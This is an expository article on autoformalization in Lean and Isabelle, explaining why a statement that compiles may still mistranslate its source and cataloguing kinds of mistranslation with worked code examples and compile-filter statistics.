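# Proof-assistant and compiler feedback in autoformalization, and its limits

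## What a proof assistant checks and what it never sees

Autoformalization is the translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language that a proof assistant can check. A proof assistant is a computer program that tests formal statements and proofs against fixed logical rules. People used to do this translation by hand, and it was slow. In *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models*, Weng, Du and colleagues (2025) report that the work on the four colour theorem took nearly five years and the work on Kepler's conjecture, about the densest packing of spheres, took more than a decade. Machine translation of mathematical statements dates from about 2018, according to *SemantEq* (2026), a paper on comparing formal statements. Large language models made it practical in 2022 for statements and in 2023 for proofs.

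A proof assistant can check a model's formal output automatically and with little effort, which is not possible for most machine-written text. Developers use the results to discard bad translations, select training data, reward models during training and show them what to repair. All of these uses depend on what the proof assistant checks, and it does not check whether the formal text means the same thing as the original.

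### Lean, Isabelle and Mathlib

The two proof assistants that matter most here are Isabelle and Lean. Isabelle originated at the University of Cambridge and the Technische Universität München, and its users collect their work in a library called the Archive of Formal Proofs. Lean is younger; the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates it to 2013. It is both a programming language and a theorem prover, and most recent work on autoformalization uses it.

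Lean checks proofs that a person or another program has written. It is not an AI system, as Rothgang (2026) tells newcomers in *Introduction to Mathlib*. Lean users share a large library called Mathlib, so they don't have to start from nothing. In August 2026 Rothgang counted about 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in it, many of them automatically generated, from 770 contributors. Twenty-eight maintainers decide what goes in, and experts audit the definitions and statements. This human review matters because a formal statement is only as good as the definitions it uses.

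### Reading a formal theorem

A theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof, and the two are easy to tell apart on the page. Here is the inequality between the geometric and arithmetic means of two numbers, which Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (2026), also use as a first example for mathematicians:

```lean
theorem mean_ineq (u v : ℝ) (hu : 0 ≤ u) (hv : 0 ≤ v) :
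    Real.sqrt (u * v) ≤ (u + v) / 2 := by
  sorry
```

The word `theorem` opens the declaration, and `mean_ineq` is a name the writer chose. The first bracket introduces two real numbers, `u` and `v`. The next two brackets are hypotheses, with `hu` labeling the assumption that `u` is not negative and `hv` labeling the same assumption about `v`. The colon at the end of the first line separates the assumptions from the conclusion, which is the second line up to `:=`. In ordinary notation, the statement is $\sqrt{uv} \le (u+v)/2$ for all real $u, v \ge 0$.

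Everything after `:=` belongs to the proof. The word `by` opens a list of proof steps, which Lean users call tactics. The only step here is `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A real proof would put something like this in its place:

```lean
  rw [Real.sqrt_mul hu v]
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (Real.sqrt u - Real.sqrt v),
    Real.sq_sqrt hu, Real.sq_sqrt hv]
```

The first step rewrites $\sqrt{uv}$ as $\sqrt u\,\sqrt v$, which is valid because of `hu`. The second step gives an arithmetic tactic the facts that $(\sqrt u - \sqrt v)^2$ is not negative, $(\sqrt u)^2 = u$, and $(\sqrt v)^2 = v$. Expanding the square gives $u - 2\sqrt u\,\sqrt v + v \ge 0$, which is the claim rearranged. The proof doesn't change the two lines above it, so a reader who only wants to know what the theorem claims can stop at `:=`.

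### From text to verdict

Lean works through a file one declaration at a time, in stages that the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* sets out.

Parsing comes first and turns the characters into a syntax tree. A missing bracket stops the process here.

The next stage, elaboration, translates the readable text into Lean's core language, where nothing is implicit. Lean expands notation, looks up every name, works out the type of every expression (real number, function, statement and so on) and checks whether the types fit together. In the example, Lean determines at this stage that `2` is the real number 2 and that `/` is division of real numbers. Elaboration fails if a proof names a lemma that does not exist in Mathlib or supplies the number `u` where a lemma needs the fact `hu`. During elaboration Lean also runs the tactics, which are small programs that produce a proof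 written out in full in the core language.

That finished proof goes to the kernel, the small core of the system that makes the final check. In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of it is an expression of that type. Checking a proof means checking that the expression has the stated type, and the kernel is a type checker that does little else. The reason for having a kernel is that it is small. Tactics, language models and search programs that run thousands of attempts can all have bugs without endangering the result, as long as the kernel is correct. Isabelle uses the same idea, and only its kernel can create theorems. Lean's developers fixed soundness bugs in their kernel in the summer of 2026, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records one of the fixes. Independently written checkers can re-check all of Mathlib, as the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* shows.

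"Compiles" can mean that Lean has checked a complete proof or only that it has accepted a statement. When a statement ends in `sorry`, Lean fills the gap with a special axiom, prints a warning and accepts the declaration. This establishes that the statement is well-formed and well-typed, but not that it is true. For example, a theorem stating that `2 + 2 = 5` compiles if its proof is `sorry`.

Acceptance means much more when the proof is complete. *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026) says that it then establishes the formal statement "relative to the axioms and assumptions used". This qualification matters in practice because a proof can look finished while a lemma it relies on still ends in `sorry`. Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, an ordinary finished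 theorem should show nothing beyond three standard axioms of Lean's logic, and an entry called `sorryAx` means there is a gap in the proof or in something it depends on.

### Two translation tasks

"Autoformalization" covers two tasks, and a proof assistant's verdict means something different in each. Statement autoformalization translates only the claim and leaves the proof open, so its output is typically a theorem that ends in `sorry`. *Sage* (2026), a system for this task, requires the output to be well-typed and to contain exactly one `sorry`, which closes the main declaration. *Sage* treats this "syntactic validity" as separate from faithfulness to the source, and the compiler checks only syntactic validity.

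Proof autoformalization translates a written argument into a formal proof that the proof assistant's kernel accepts. Some writers use the term more loosely, as in the lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, where it means finding any accepted proof of a given formal statement, whether or not the proof follows a text. In both senses, the difficulty is search. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, so a model can make a thousand attempts and the kernel will reject the invalid ones. Formalizing a statement is difficult because the result must be faithful, meaning that it makes the same claim as its source, and the kernel has no comparable way to reject an unfaithful statement.

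### The source text is not an input

Let $x$ be the source text and $y$ the formal text. For fixed versions of Lean and Mathlib, let $V(y) = 1$ if the proof assistant accepts $y$, and $0$ otherwise. Let $F(x, y) = 1$ if $y$ is faithful to $x$, and $0$ otherwise. Developers want to know $F(x, y)$, but the proof assistant computes $V(y)$, which does not depend on $x$.

A text that does not compile makes no formal claim, so it cannot make the right one. Compilation is therefore a necessary condition for faithfulness: $F(x, y) = 1$ implies $V(y) = 1$, and rejecting texts that fail to compile never discards a translation that is faithful as it stands. The converse is false. Take $y$ to be the inequality above. Let $x$ be the sentence "the geometric mean of two non-negative reals is at most their arithmetic mean" and $x'$ the sentence "every prime greater than two is odd". Then $F(x, y) = 1$ and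 $F(x', y) = 0$, while $V(y)$ is the same in both cases, so no function of $V(y)$ alone can equal $F$. The same argument applies to error messages, which carry far more detail than the verdict but also depend only on $y$.

One consequence is easy to compute. Since every faithful translation compiles, the share of faithful ones among those that compile is

$$P(F = 1 \mid V = 1) = \frac{P(F = 1)}{P(V = 1)}.$$

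Suppose that 90 of a model's 100 translations compile and 60 of those are also judged faithful. The compile–faithfulness gap is the share of outputs that compile minus the share that both compile and are judged faithful, which here is 30 percentage points. If further training raises the number that compile to 98 but leaves the number of faithful ones at 60, the compile rate improves, but the faithful share of the translations that compile falls from two thirds to about 61%. Compiling is then weaker evidence that a translation is faithful.

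*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) reports a pilot study in which 19% of a state-of-the-art system's translations of graduate-level analysis differed in meaning from the source in at least one way.

### A false Fermat's Last Theorem

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, gives a compact example in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The source text is familiar. In the wording on Lean's page about the project, no positive integers satisfy $x^n + y^n = z^n$ when $n$ is at least 3. Apart from names and layout, Buzzard's Lean version is this:

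```lean
def FermatClaim : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

`Prop` is Lean's type of statements, so the code names a statement without trying to prove it. The second line is the statement that for all natural numbers $a, b, c, n$, if $n \ge 3$ then $a^n + b^n \ne c^n$. It looks right and compiles without a warning.

Buzzard's version is also false. Lean's natural numbers `ℕ` include zero, so $a = b = c = 0$ with $n = 3$ is a counterexample, and so is $0^3 + 5^3 = 5^3$. The word "positive" in the source excluded all of these cases, but the formal version has no equivalent condition. Mathlib's statement of the theorem keeps the condition by ruling out only solutions in which none of $a$, $b$ and $c$ is zero. In the notation above, Buzzard's version has $V(y) = 1$ and $F(x, y) = 0$.

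This particular mistranslation is false, so anyone who tries to prove it will find that no proof compiles. A mistranslation that is true can't be detected this way. Mickus and Petkevičius (2026), in *ProofVMM*, construct one from the inequality of means by changing the hypotheses to `1 ≤ u` and `1 ≤ v`. The new theorem is strictly weaker than the textbook claim because it excludes every pair in which either number is below 1. Lean accepts the statement and will also accept a complete proof of it. Dropped conditions and needless extra ones are only two of the many ways a statement can be wrong and still compile.

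### Who writes the target

Whether an accepted proof is good evidence therefore depends on where the statement came from. For a formal text $(s, p)$, where $s$ is the statement and $p$ the proof, acceptance shows only that $p$ proves $s$. That is enough if a person fixed $s$ in advance and checked that it is faithful to $x$, because the only remaining question was whether a proof exists. If a model wrote both $s$ and $p$, it remains open whether $s$ is faithful to $x$.

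Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much of a proof can go unread when the goal is fixed in advance. According to Anthropic's technical report, a team of AI agents worked largely autonomously for eleven days, while humans wrote only the one-line statement of the goal in Lean. The result ran to 13 million lines by Buzzard's account, including thousands of intermediate statements. A strange or useless intermediate statement cannot damage the result, because the kernel has checked the whole chain down to the axioms. Mickus and Petkevičius point out that people need to audit only the final statement and the definitions it depends on.

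The remaining loophole is that the submitted file might prove something other than the agreed goal, and a tool called `comparator` closes it. A trusted person writes a challenge file that contains the goal with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the other party submits a file with the proof filled in. The tool checks that the two statements match exactly, including every definition they use, that the kernel accepts the proof, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that this test confirmed that its statement of the theorem matches Mathlib's.

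But when the model chooses the goals, they can be wrong, and its own review may miss the errors. *AI4SLT* (2026), which formalizes part of statistical learning theory, reports that three wrong target statements survived several rounds of review by the AI itself. One was an inequality that does not follow from its hypotheses. The agent kept leaving `sorry` in the proofs and proposing ever larger rewrites until a human constructed counterexamples showing that the statements were wrong. The paper recommends that a human review every target before anyone attempts a proof.

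Human review helps, but people mistranslate too. People formalized and reviewed the 50 statements in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) by hand, but AI audits before release found formalization errors in 11 of them. In 7 others, the audits found that the published paper had left out an assumption, mostly a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a larger collection of open problems in Lean, which also requires human review of every contribution. By October 2026, the collection held 3,604 statements and had merged 511 corrections of misformalizations.

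Problem 124 on the list of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for example, had a formal version that was weaker than the one he intended. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that nobody noticed the error until Aristotle, an AI prover built by the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of the weaker version.

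## Mistranslated statements that still compile

A mistranslated statement can be false, like Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem, or true but too narrow, like the inequality of means restricted to numbers of at least 1. A proof of the formal statement may settle the original claim, settle part of it, or have no bearing on it.

### What a proof of the wrong statement shows

Let $P$ be the claim in the source and $Q$ the formal statement. A convenient $P$ is the twin prime conjecture, an open problem: there are infinitely many primes $p$ for which $p+2$ is also prime. Lean accepts all six of these definitions:

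```lean
def Faithful : Prop := {p : ℕ | p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime}.Infinite
def Stronger : Prop := {p : ℕ | p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime ∧ (p + 6).Prime}.Infinite
def Weaker : Prop := {p : ℕ | p.Prime}.Infinite
def Incomparable : Prop := {p : ℕ | p.Prime ∧ (p + 4).Prime}.Infinite
def Vacuous : Prop := {p : ℕ | p.Prime → (p + 2).Prime}.Infinite
def Refutable : Prop := ∀ p : ℕ, p.Prime → (p + 2).Prime
```

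`Stronger` adds the requirement that $p+6$ also be prime. A proof of it would also prove $P$, since every such triple contains a twin pair. But a stronger statement may be false, or much harder to prove, when $P$ is true, so a failure to prove it is no evidence against $P$. `Weaker` omits the requirement that $p+2$ be prime. It follows from $P$, but Euclid's proof of it does not settle $P$. `Incomparable` replaces the 2 in the source with a 4, and mathematicians know of no proof that either claim implies the other.

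`Vacuous` replaces "and" with an arrow. An implication with a false premise is true, so the set contains every number that is not prime and is infinite however the primes are distributed. `Refutable` replaces "infinitely many" with "all", and 7 is a counterexample because 9 is not prime.

| $Q$ compared with $P$ | What a proof of $Q$ shows | What a disproof of $Q$ shows |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger ($Q$ implies $P$) | $P$ is true | Nothing about $P$ |
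| Weaker ($P$ implies $Q$) | At most a part of $P$ | $P$ is false |
| Incomparable | Nothing about $P$ | Nothing about $P$ |
| Vacuous | Nothing about $P$ | No disproof exists |
| False | No proof exists | Nothing about $P$, unless $P$ implies $Q$ |

In ordinary logic, any two true statements imply each other. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of "there are infinitely many odd numbers" and "there are infinitely many prime numbers". Both are true, so Lean can verify an implication in each direction, yet neither is a translation of the other. In the table, "$Q$ implies $P$" therefore means that some argument leads from $Q$ to $P$ and makes real use of $Q$. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), a study of statement autoformalization, applies this requirement in its equivalence test, which rejects an implication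 if its proof ignores the premise. The paper still treats a passed test as evidence, but not proof, that two statements mean the same thing.

A proof can also establish a stronger result than its formal statement. *Formal Conjectures* describes the flaw in the formal version of Erdős Problem 124 as an unintended extra hypothesis, which makes the statement weaker, and reports that Aristotle's proof never relied on it. If so, the proof also covers the statement without that hypothesis. This is hard to reconcile with the account in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, where the proof exploits the weaker wording. When the only defect is an extra hypothesis, one can test whether the proof needs it by deleting it and compiling the proof again.

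### Causes

*Formal Conjectures* sorts 291 corrected misformalizations by cause. In 140 of them, the translator misrepresented something explicit in the source, for example by using the wrong quantifier or omitting a hypothesis. Another 103 came from how Lean represents types and operations, and 9 from how it parses syntax such as brackets. In 23 cases the source relied on an unstated convention, and in the remaining 16 the source was wrong or misquoted. The count includes only errors that somebody noticed, so subtle ones are probably underrepresented.

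Other classifications overlap with this one. *Lean Atlas* (2026) also lists mismatched definitions and the replacement of the goal with a different one. *FormalRx* (2026) separates over-strengthened statements from over-weakened ones.

### Dropped hypotheses

*The Faithfulness Gap* uses the extreme value theorem as its example. The source sentence is "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." This is a faithful version, with the names changed:

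```lean
theorem max_attained {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by
  sorry
```

Without the hypothesis `hne`, the statement still compiles but is false, because the empty set is compact and contains no point $x$. The source sentence omits the condition that the set is nonempty, so a word-for-word translation produces the false version.

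Translators also lose definitions that the source gives in passing. One problem in ProverBench, a set of Lean problems, concerns integer solutions of $x^2+y^2-1=4xy$ and uses $u$ as shorthand for $y-2x$. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* points out that the Lean version introduces `u` as an arbitrary integer and never connects it to `x` and `y`. The claim is false because the theorem now makes it about every integer $u$.

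Dropping a hypothesis can be harmless, however. The same audit criticizes the Lean version of an exercise from Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook. Given a linear map $T$ on a finite-dimensional space $V$, the exercise is to show that $V$ has a subspace $U$ that meets the null space of $T$ only in 0 and that $T$ maps onto the whole range of $T$. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional", which the audit calls essential, but the result holds without it. Any complement of the null space will serve as $U$, and the axiom of choice, one of Lean's standard axioms, supplies a complement in every vector space. The formal statement is stronger than the exercise and true, so a proof of it would prove the exercise too.

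### Quantifiers and brackets

Swapping the two quantifiers in the last line of the extreme value theorem gives a statement that is easy to prove:

```lean
theorem max_attained_swapped {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by
  intro y hy
  exact ⟨y, hy, le_refl (f y)⟩
```

The original requires a single point $x$ at which $f$ is at least as large as anywhere else. With the quantifiers swapped, $x$ may depend on $y$, so choosing $x = y$ proves the statement without using compactness or continuity. *The Faithfulness Gap* describes this as the most likely kind of failure in practice, because the statement remains provable.

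A subtler case comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested an agent made of a language model with access to Lean and search tools. The source theorem concerns an analytic function $g$ on a domain $Z$, which is a connected open region of the complex plane. It says that $g$ has a logarithm, meaning an analytic $G$ with $g = e^G$, exactly when two conditions hold. The function $g$ must never be 0, and it must carry every loop in $Z$ to a loop that shrinks to a point without crossing 0. Apart from names, the agent rendered the condition on loops like this:

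```lean
∀ a : Z, ∀ loop : Path a a,
  ∃ c : Path (g a) (g a), c.Homotopic (Path.refl (g a))
```

The variable `loop` is never used after it is introduced. The condition requires only that some path `c` shrink to a point, which a constant path does, so it always holds. The theorem therefore reduces to the claim that every analytic function without zeros on a domain has a logarithm, which is false for $g(z) = z$ on the plane without 0. Replacing `c` with the image of `loop` would not be enough to repair the condition, because the code allows paths to shrink anywhere in the complex plane, including across 0, and every loop in the full plane shrinks to a point.

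A misplaced bracket can change a statement's meaning without stopping it from compiling. One question about a function $f$ in *Formal Conjectures* asks whether the upper limit of $f(n)/n$ is infinite. An early version put the closing bracket after "$= \infty$", so Lean took the upper limit of a sequence of statements, each of the form "$f(n)/n = \infty$". This compiles because Mathlib orders truth values, with false below true, and an upper limit makes sense in any such order. The resulting statement means that $f(n)/n$ is infinite for infinitely many $n$, which is false because every $f(n)$ is finite.

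### Contradictory hypotheses

If no object satisfies all the hypotheses of a theorem, then any conclusion follows. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* found this in an earlier version of a problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. The hypothesis was that no number smaller than $N$ is a period of a certain word. The following example makes the same mistake for an infinite sequence `w`:

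```lean
theorem least_period {α : Type} (w : ℕ → α) (N : ℕ) (hN : 0 < N)
    (hper : ∀ i, w (i + N) = w i)
    (hmin : ∀ m < N, ¬ ∀ i, w (i + m) = w i) :
    2 + 2 = 5 := by
  exact (hmin 0 hN (fun _ => rfl)).elim
```

The hypothesis `hmin` should make $N$ the smallest positive period, but it also covers $m = 0$. Shifting a sequence by 0 places changes nothing, so 0 is always a period and `hmin` contradicts itself. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepts the proof that $2 + 2 = 5$ and would also accept the intended conclusion.

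The contradiction can be inside a definition, where it is harder to see. *Formal Conjectures* once defined a polynomial with odd coefficients by requiring the coefficient of $x^i$ to be odd for every natural number $i$. Above the degree all coefficients are 0, which is even, so no polynomial qualified. Every theorem about all such polynomials would have been vacuous. The correction restricts $i$ to at most the degree.

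### True placeholders

When Mathlib lacks a concept, a model may define it as `True`, Lean's name for the statement that always holds. Zhang and colleagues found such placeholders among the rejected outputs of the systems they tested. A small example shows the effect:

```lean
def SolvableByRadicals (p : Polynomial ℚ) : Prop := True

theorem cubic_solvable (p : Polynomial ℚ) (hp : p.natDegree = 3) :
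    SolvableByRadicals p := by
  exact True.intro
```

The theorem looks like the classical result that root formulas exist for cubic equations. The same proof would compile with 5 in place of 3, although the result is false for equations of degree five. The last three lines look normal, and the fault is visible only in the definition.

### Two structures on one type

In Lean, square brackets in a theorem's header attach structure to a type, for example a distance between its elements. Lean then looks up the right structure automatically whenever a later expression needs one. Trouble starts when a header attaches two structures that should be the same. This is an attempt at the theorem that every compact metric space is complete:

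```lean
theorem complete_of_compact (X : Type*) [TopologicalSpace X]
    [CompactSpace X] [MetricSpace X] : CompleteSpace X := by
  sorry
```

A metric already determines a topology, which specifies the open sets. The header introduces a separate topology before the metric, and "compact" refers to that topology, while "complete" refers to the metric. Nothing requires the two topologies to agree, so the statement is false. For example, the rational numbers with their usual distance are not complete, but they are compact under the topology whose only open sets are the empty set and the whole space. Deleting `[TopologicalSpace X]` and putting `[MetricSpace X]` before `[CompactSpace X]` fixes the statement.

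Strong models also make this mistake. Zhang and colleagues describe Claude Opus 5.5's translation of a theorem that counts the abelian groups with $n$ elements, where the order of multiplication does not matter. Two groups count as one if they are isomorphic, that is, if their multiplication tables match once the elements are renamed. The theorem gives this count as a product of partition numbers, which are the numbers of ways to write an integer as a sum. The model's version considers group structures on `Fin n`, Lean's type of the numbers from 0 to $n-1$. But `Fin n` already has a default multiplication, and Lean used it on both sides of every comparison instead of the multiplications of the two structures. Every structure therefore counts as isomorphic to every other, and the count is always 1. The statement is false for $n = 4$, where the product of partition numbers is 2.

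In another of their cases, the translated statement requires a group to be isomorphic to the integers modulo $2p$ under multiplication. No group can be, because 0 has no multiplicative inverse. Most of the human reviewers accepted the translation.

### Default values for undefined terms

A function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type. Mathlib therefore assigns values to expressions that a textbook would call undefined:

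```lean
example : (5 : ℝ) / 0 = 0 := div_zero 5
example : (3 : ℕ) - 5 = 0 := rfl
example : sInf (∅ : Set ℕ) = 0 := Nat.sInf_empty
```

In Mathlib, `sInf` returns the smallest element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. Lean's reference manual describes subtraction of natural numbers as "truncated at 0", and Mathlib defines the square root of a negative real number as 0. Such conventions are convenient. For example, dividing a real number by 0 also gives 0, so the rule $(a+b)/c = a/c + b/c$ needs no condition on $c$. But they can also make a statement that looks right false. "If $a - b = 0$, then $a = b$" is false for natural numbers in Lean, for example when $a = 3$ and $b = 5$. A Lean add-on in the Zulip Chat Archive, a record of discussions among Lean users, prints a warning at such expressions, but Lean still accepts them.

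The type of a number can change the answer to a question. *Formal Conjectures* gives the example of asking for the value of `1 / 2 * 2` without specifying the type. Lean determines the type only after processing both sides of the equation, so 1 is a correct answer among the rationals and 0 is a correct answer among the natural numbers, where `1 / 2` rounds down to 0.

A matrix example from Zhang and colleagues combines a default value with an unstated assumption. The source theorem takes a nonempty set of $n \times n$ real matrices. If products and inverses of its members never leave the set, the identity matrix must be one of them. Their agent's translation amounts to this:

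```lean
theorem identity_mem (n : ℕ) (G : Set (Matrix (Fin n) (Fin n) ℝ))
    (hne : G.Nonempty)
    (hmul : ∀ A B, A ∈ G → B ∈ G → A * B ∈ G)
    (hinv : ∀ A, A ∈ G → A⁻¹ ∈ G) :
    (1 : Matrix (Fin n) (Fin n) ℝ) ∈ G := by
  sorry
```

The usual proof takes any matrix $A$ in the set and multiplies it by its inverse to get the identity. But Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix then satisfies every hypothesis, but for $n \ge 1$ it does not contain the identity. A mathematician would assume that the matrices are invertible, while the Lean version needs this as an explicit hypothesis. The error is easy to miss. Two language models graded the translation 6 and 10 out of 10, and three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

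Mathlib's `HasSum` can also mislead. The name suggests ordinary convergence, but for real numbers it requires absolute convergence, which excludes series such as $1 - \frac12 + \frac13 - \cdots$. One output in the same study used `HasSum` as a hypothesis where the source assumes only convergence. The resulting theorem is weaker than the source, yet both language models and two of three reviewers accepted it.

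### The same problem in Isabelle

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* audited only Lean, but expects the same kinds of fault in other proof assistants, with different conventions for undefined terms. The matrix example has a close counterpart in Isabelle/HOL, the most widely used version of Isabelle, where every function also returns a value for every input and the inverse of the real number 0 is 0:

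```isabelle
lemma one_mem:
  fixes G :: "real set"
  assumes "G ≠ {}"
    and "∀a∈G. ∀b∈G. a * b ∈ G"
    and "∀a∈G. inverse a ∈ G"
  shows "1 ∈ G"
  sorry
```

The set $\{0\}$ is again a counterexample. However, Isabelle does not always pick a definite default. The expression `LEAST n. P n` stands for the smallest natural number with property `P`. If there is none, the expression still denotes some natural number, but the axioms do not determine which one. An identity that holds for all natural numbers therefore holds for this one, so a proof about "the least $n$" can succeed when no such $n$ exists.

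### Hidden presuppositions and undecidability

The phrase "the least $n$" presupposes that such an $n$ exists. Bastounis and colleagues argue from such cases that faithful autoformalization is harder than the halting problem, which is deciding whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every input.

Their example is a textbook that lists polynomials $p_0, p_1, p_2, \dots$ with integer coefficients in the variables $n, x_1, \dots, x_k$. For a particular $e$, the textbook defines $n_e$ as the least natural number $n$ for which $p_e(n, x_1, \dots, x_k) = 0$ has no solution in natural numbers $x_1, \dots, x_k$. It then sets $r_e = 1/(n_e + 1)$ and states that $(r_e + 1)^2 = r_e^2 + 2r_e + 1$. The identity is trivial, but $r_e$ is a number only if $n_e$ exists.

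Take $p(n, x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - n$. For every $n$ there is a solution, namely $x_1 = n$ and $x_2 = 0$, so there is no least $n$ without one. Lean nevertheless accepts the following code, which is adapted from the paper:

```lean
def NoSolution (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∀ x₁ x₂ : ℕ, (x₁ : ℤ) + x₂ - n ≠ 0
noncomputable def leastN : ℕ := sInf {n | NoSolution n}
noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (leastN + 1)
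theorem identity_r : (r + 1) ^ 2 = r ^ 2 + 2 * r + 1 := by ring
```

The set is empty, `sInf` returns 0, and `r` becomes 1. The authors conclude that a trustworthy translator must refuse whenever $n_e$ does not exist. To do so for every $e$, it would have to decide membership in the set

$$D = \{e : \text{for some } n,\ p_e(n, x_1, \dots, x_k) \ne 0 \text{ for all } x_1, \dots, x_k\}.$$

The proof that no algorithm can do this uses the negative solution of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asked for a method to decide whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. Work on that problem showed that for every program there is a polynomial $q(n, x_1, \dots, x_9)$ that has a root exactly when the program stops on input $n$, so "the least $n$ without a solution" exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. A translator that could decide membership in $D$ could therefore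 determine whether any given program stops on all inputs.

That question is harder than the halting problem. A device that answered every halting question correctly could check the inputs one by one and would eventually find one on which the program runs forever, if one exists. If the program stops on every input, this search never ends, and by a standard theorem no other way of using the device can answer the question in every case. Bastounis and colleagues then add further alternating "for all" and "there exists" conditions to the definition of $n$, which makes the problem as hard as any given level of a standard infinite hierarchy of undecidable problems. This is what they mean when they say informally that faithful autoformalization is "harder than any computational problem".

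The theorem is sound, but it rules out only a procedure that answers in every case and is never wrong. A translator that sometimes answers "I don't know" can avoid errors of this kind, and the authors conclude that a system must admit ignorance in many cases. Human translators have no method that works for every $e$ either.

The argument also depends on how one reads the textbook's sentence. Lean has a way to express "the least $n$" without a default value, and *Formal Conjectures* uses it for questions that ask for a smallest number:

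```lean
theorem identity_exists : ∃ n : ℕ, IsLeast {m | NoSolution m} n ∧
    ((1 / (n + 1) : ℚ) + 1) ^ 2
      = (1 / (n + 1) : ℚ) ^ 2 + 2 * (1 / (n + 1) : ℚ) + 1 := by
  sorry
```

This version asserts that a least $n$ exists and that the identity holds for it. A program could write such a statement for every polynomial on the list without knowing whether that $n$ exists. For $x_1 + x_2 - n$ the statement is false, and no proof of it will compile. If the textbook's sentence asserts that $n_e$ exists, this translation is faithful for every $e$. The undecidable problem is then proving the statement rather than translating it, and nobody expects a proof method that always succeeds. Bastounis and colleagues treat existence as a precondition for the sentence to have a translation at all, and their conclusion about translation depends on that reading.

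The theorem does little to explain how often ordinary statements are mistranslated. It is easy to determine whether the zero matrix has an inverse, and the unused loop, the swapped quantifiers and the group count involve no undecidable question. The theorem also applies equally to every system, while error rates differ widely. Zhang and colleagues identified translation errors in 66% of Goedel-Prover's compiling outputs but in only 1.5% of Gemini-2.5-Pro's. Both figures are lower bounds, because the review covered only outputs that an automatic judge had rejected.

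## Selecting formalizations and training data by compilation

A translation that fails to compile is unusable as it stands, so the simplest way to use a proof assistant is to ask a model for many translations and discard the ones that fail. Those that remain may still be wrong. Some developers filter this way to get one good translation of a given text, and others to collect pairs of ordinary and formal text for training the next model.

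### The arithmetic of a compile filter

Suppose a model produces 1,000 translations, of which 200 are faithful and compile, 100 compile but are wrong, and 700 fail to compile. A compile filter removes the 700 failures, which raises the faithful share from 20% to 67% (200 of 300). It discards no faithful translations, because all of them compile. Filtering again can't raise the share further, because the 100 wrong translations also compile.

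A filter also leaves gaps, since a problem whose only translation fails ends up with none. Sampling several translations per problem fills many of them. Suppose that every attempt at every problem independently has a 30% chance of compiling and a 20% chance of being faithful. If the developer makes $n$ attempts and picks at random among those that compile, the chance of ending up with a faithful translation is

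$$\frac{0.2}{0.3}\left(1 - 0.7^n\right).$$

This is 20% for one attempt, 55% for five and 65% for ten, and it approaches 67% but never passes it. Real gains come more slowly because attempts at the same problem are not independent. For example, a model that hasn't learned Mathlib's name for a concept will probably get it wrong again on the next try.

Raising the share of faithful translations above 67% takes information beyond the compiler's verdict, and the easiest to get is agreement among the candidates. In majority voting, the developer picks the translation that the model produced most often. Whether this helps depends on how the errors are spread across problems, and the same 67% share can come from very different spreads. If two thirds of the compiling candidates for every problem are faithful and agree with each other, the vote will nearly always pick a faithful one. If instead all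 the candidates are faithful for two thirds of the problems and all are wrong for the rest, voting changes nothing.

### Sampling and filtering in 2024

Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) tested this recipe in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, with up to 1,000 samples per statement. They had noticed that translations which failed to compile were often only slightly wrong. For example, a model might use the right vocabulary but invent a type such as `IrratNum`, which Mathlib does not have.

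In their standard setup, a model sees 12 worked examples and produces 50 translations of a statement, with some randomness so they differ. A script cuts off any attempted proof, gives the theorem a neutral name so it can't clash with one in Mathlib, and adds `sorry`. Lean checks each candidate. The researchers then choose one of those that compile at random, by majority vote, or by Self-BLEU, which picks the candidate whose wording overlaps most with the others.

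The main test used ProofNet#, the group's corrected version of a set of 371 undergraduate exercises. People judged every final translation twice. The table gives results on the test half for GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model at the time, and Llemma-7B, a small open model trained on mathematics. "Single output" means one translation, made by taking the model's most likely next word at each step. The last column is the share of compiling translations that were correct, computed from the two columns before it.

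| Model and method | Compiles | Correct | Correct among compiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, single output | 42.9% | 31.0% | 72% |
| GPT-4o, filter and random choice | 70.1% | 42.9% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, filter and Self-BLEU | 70.1% | 45.1% | 64% |
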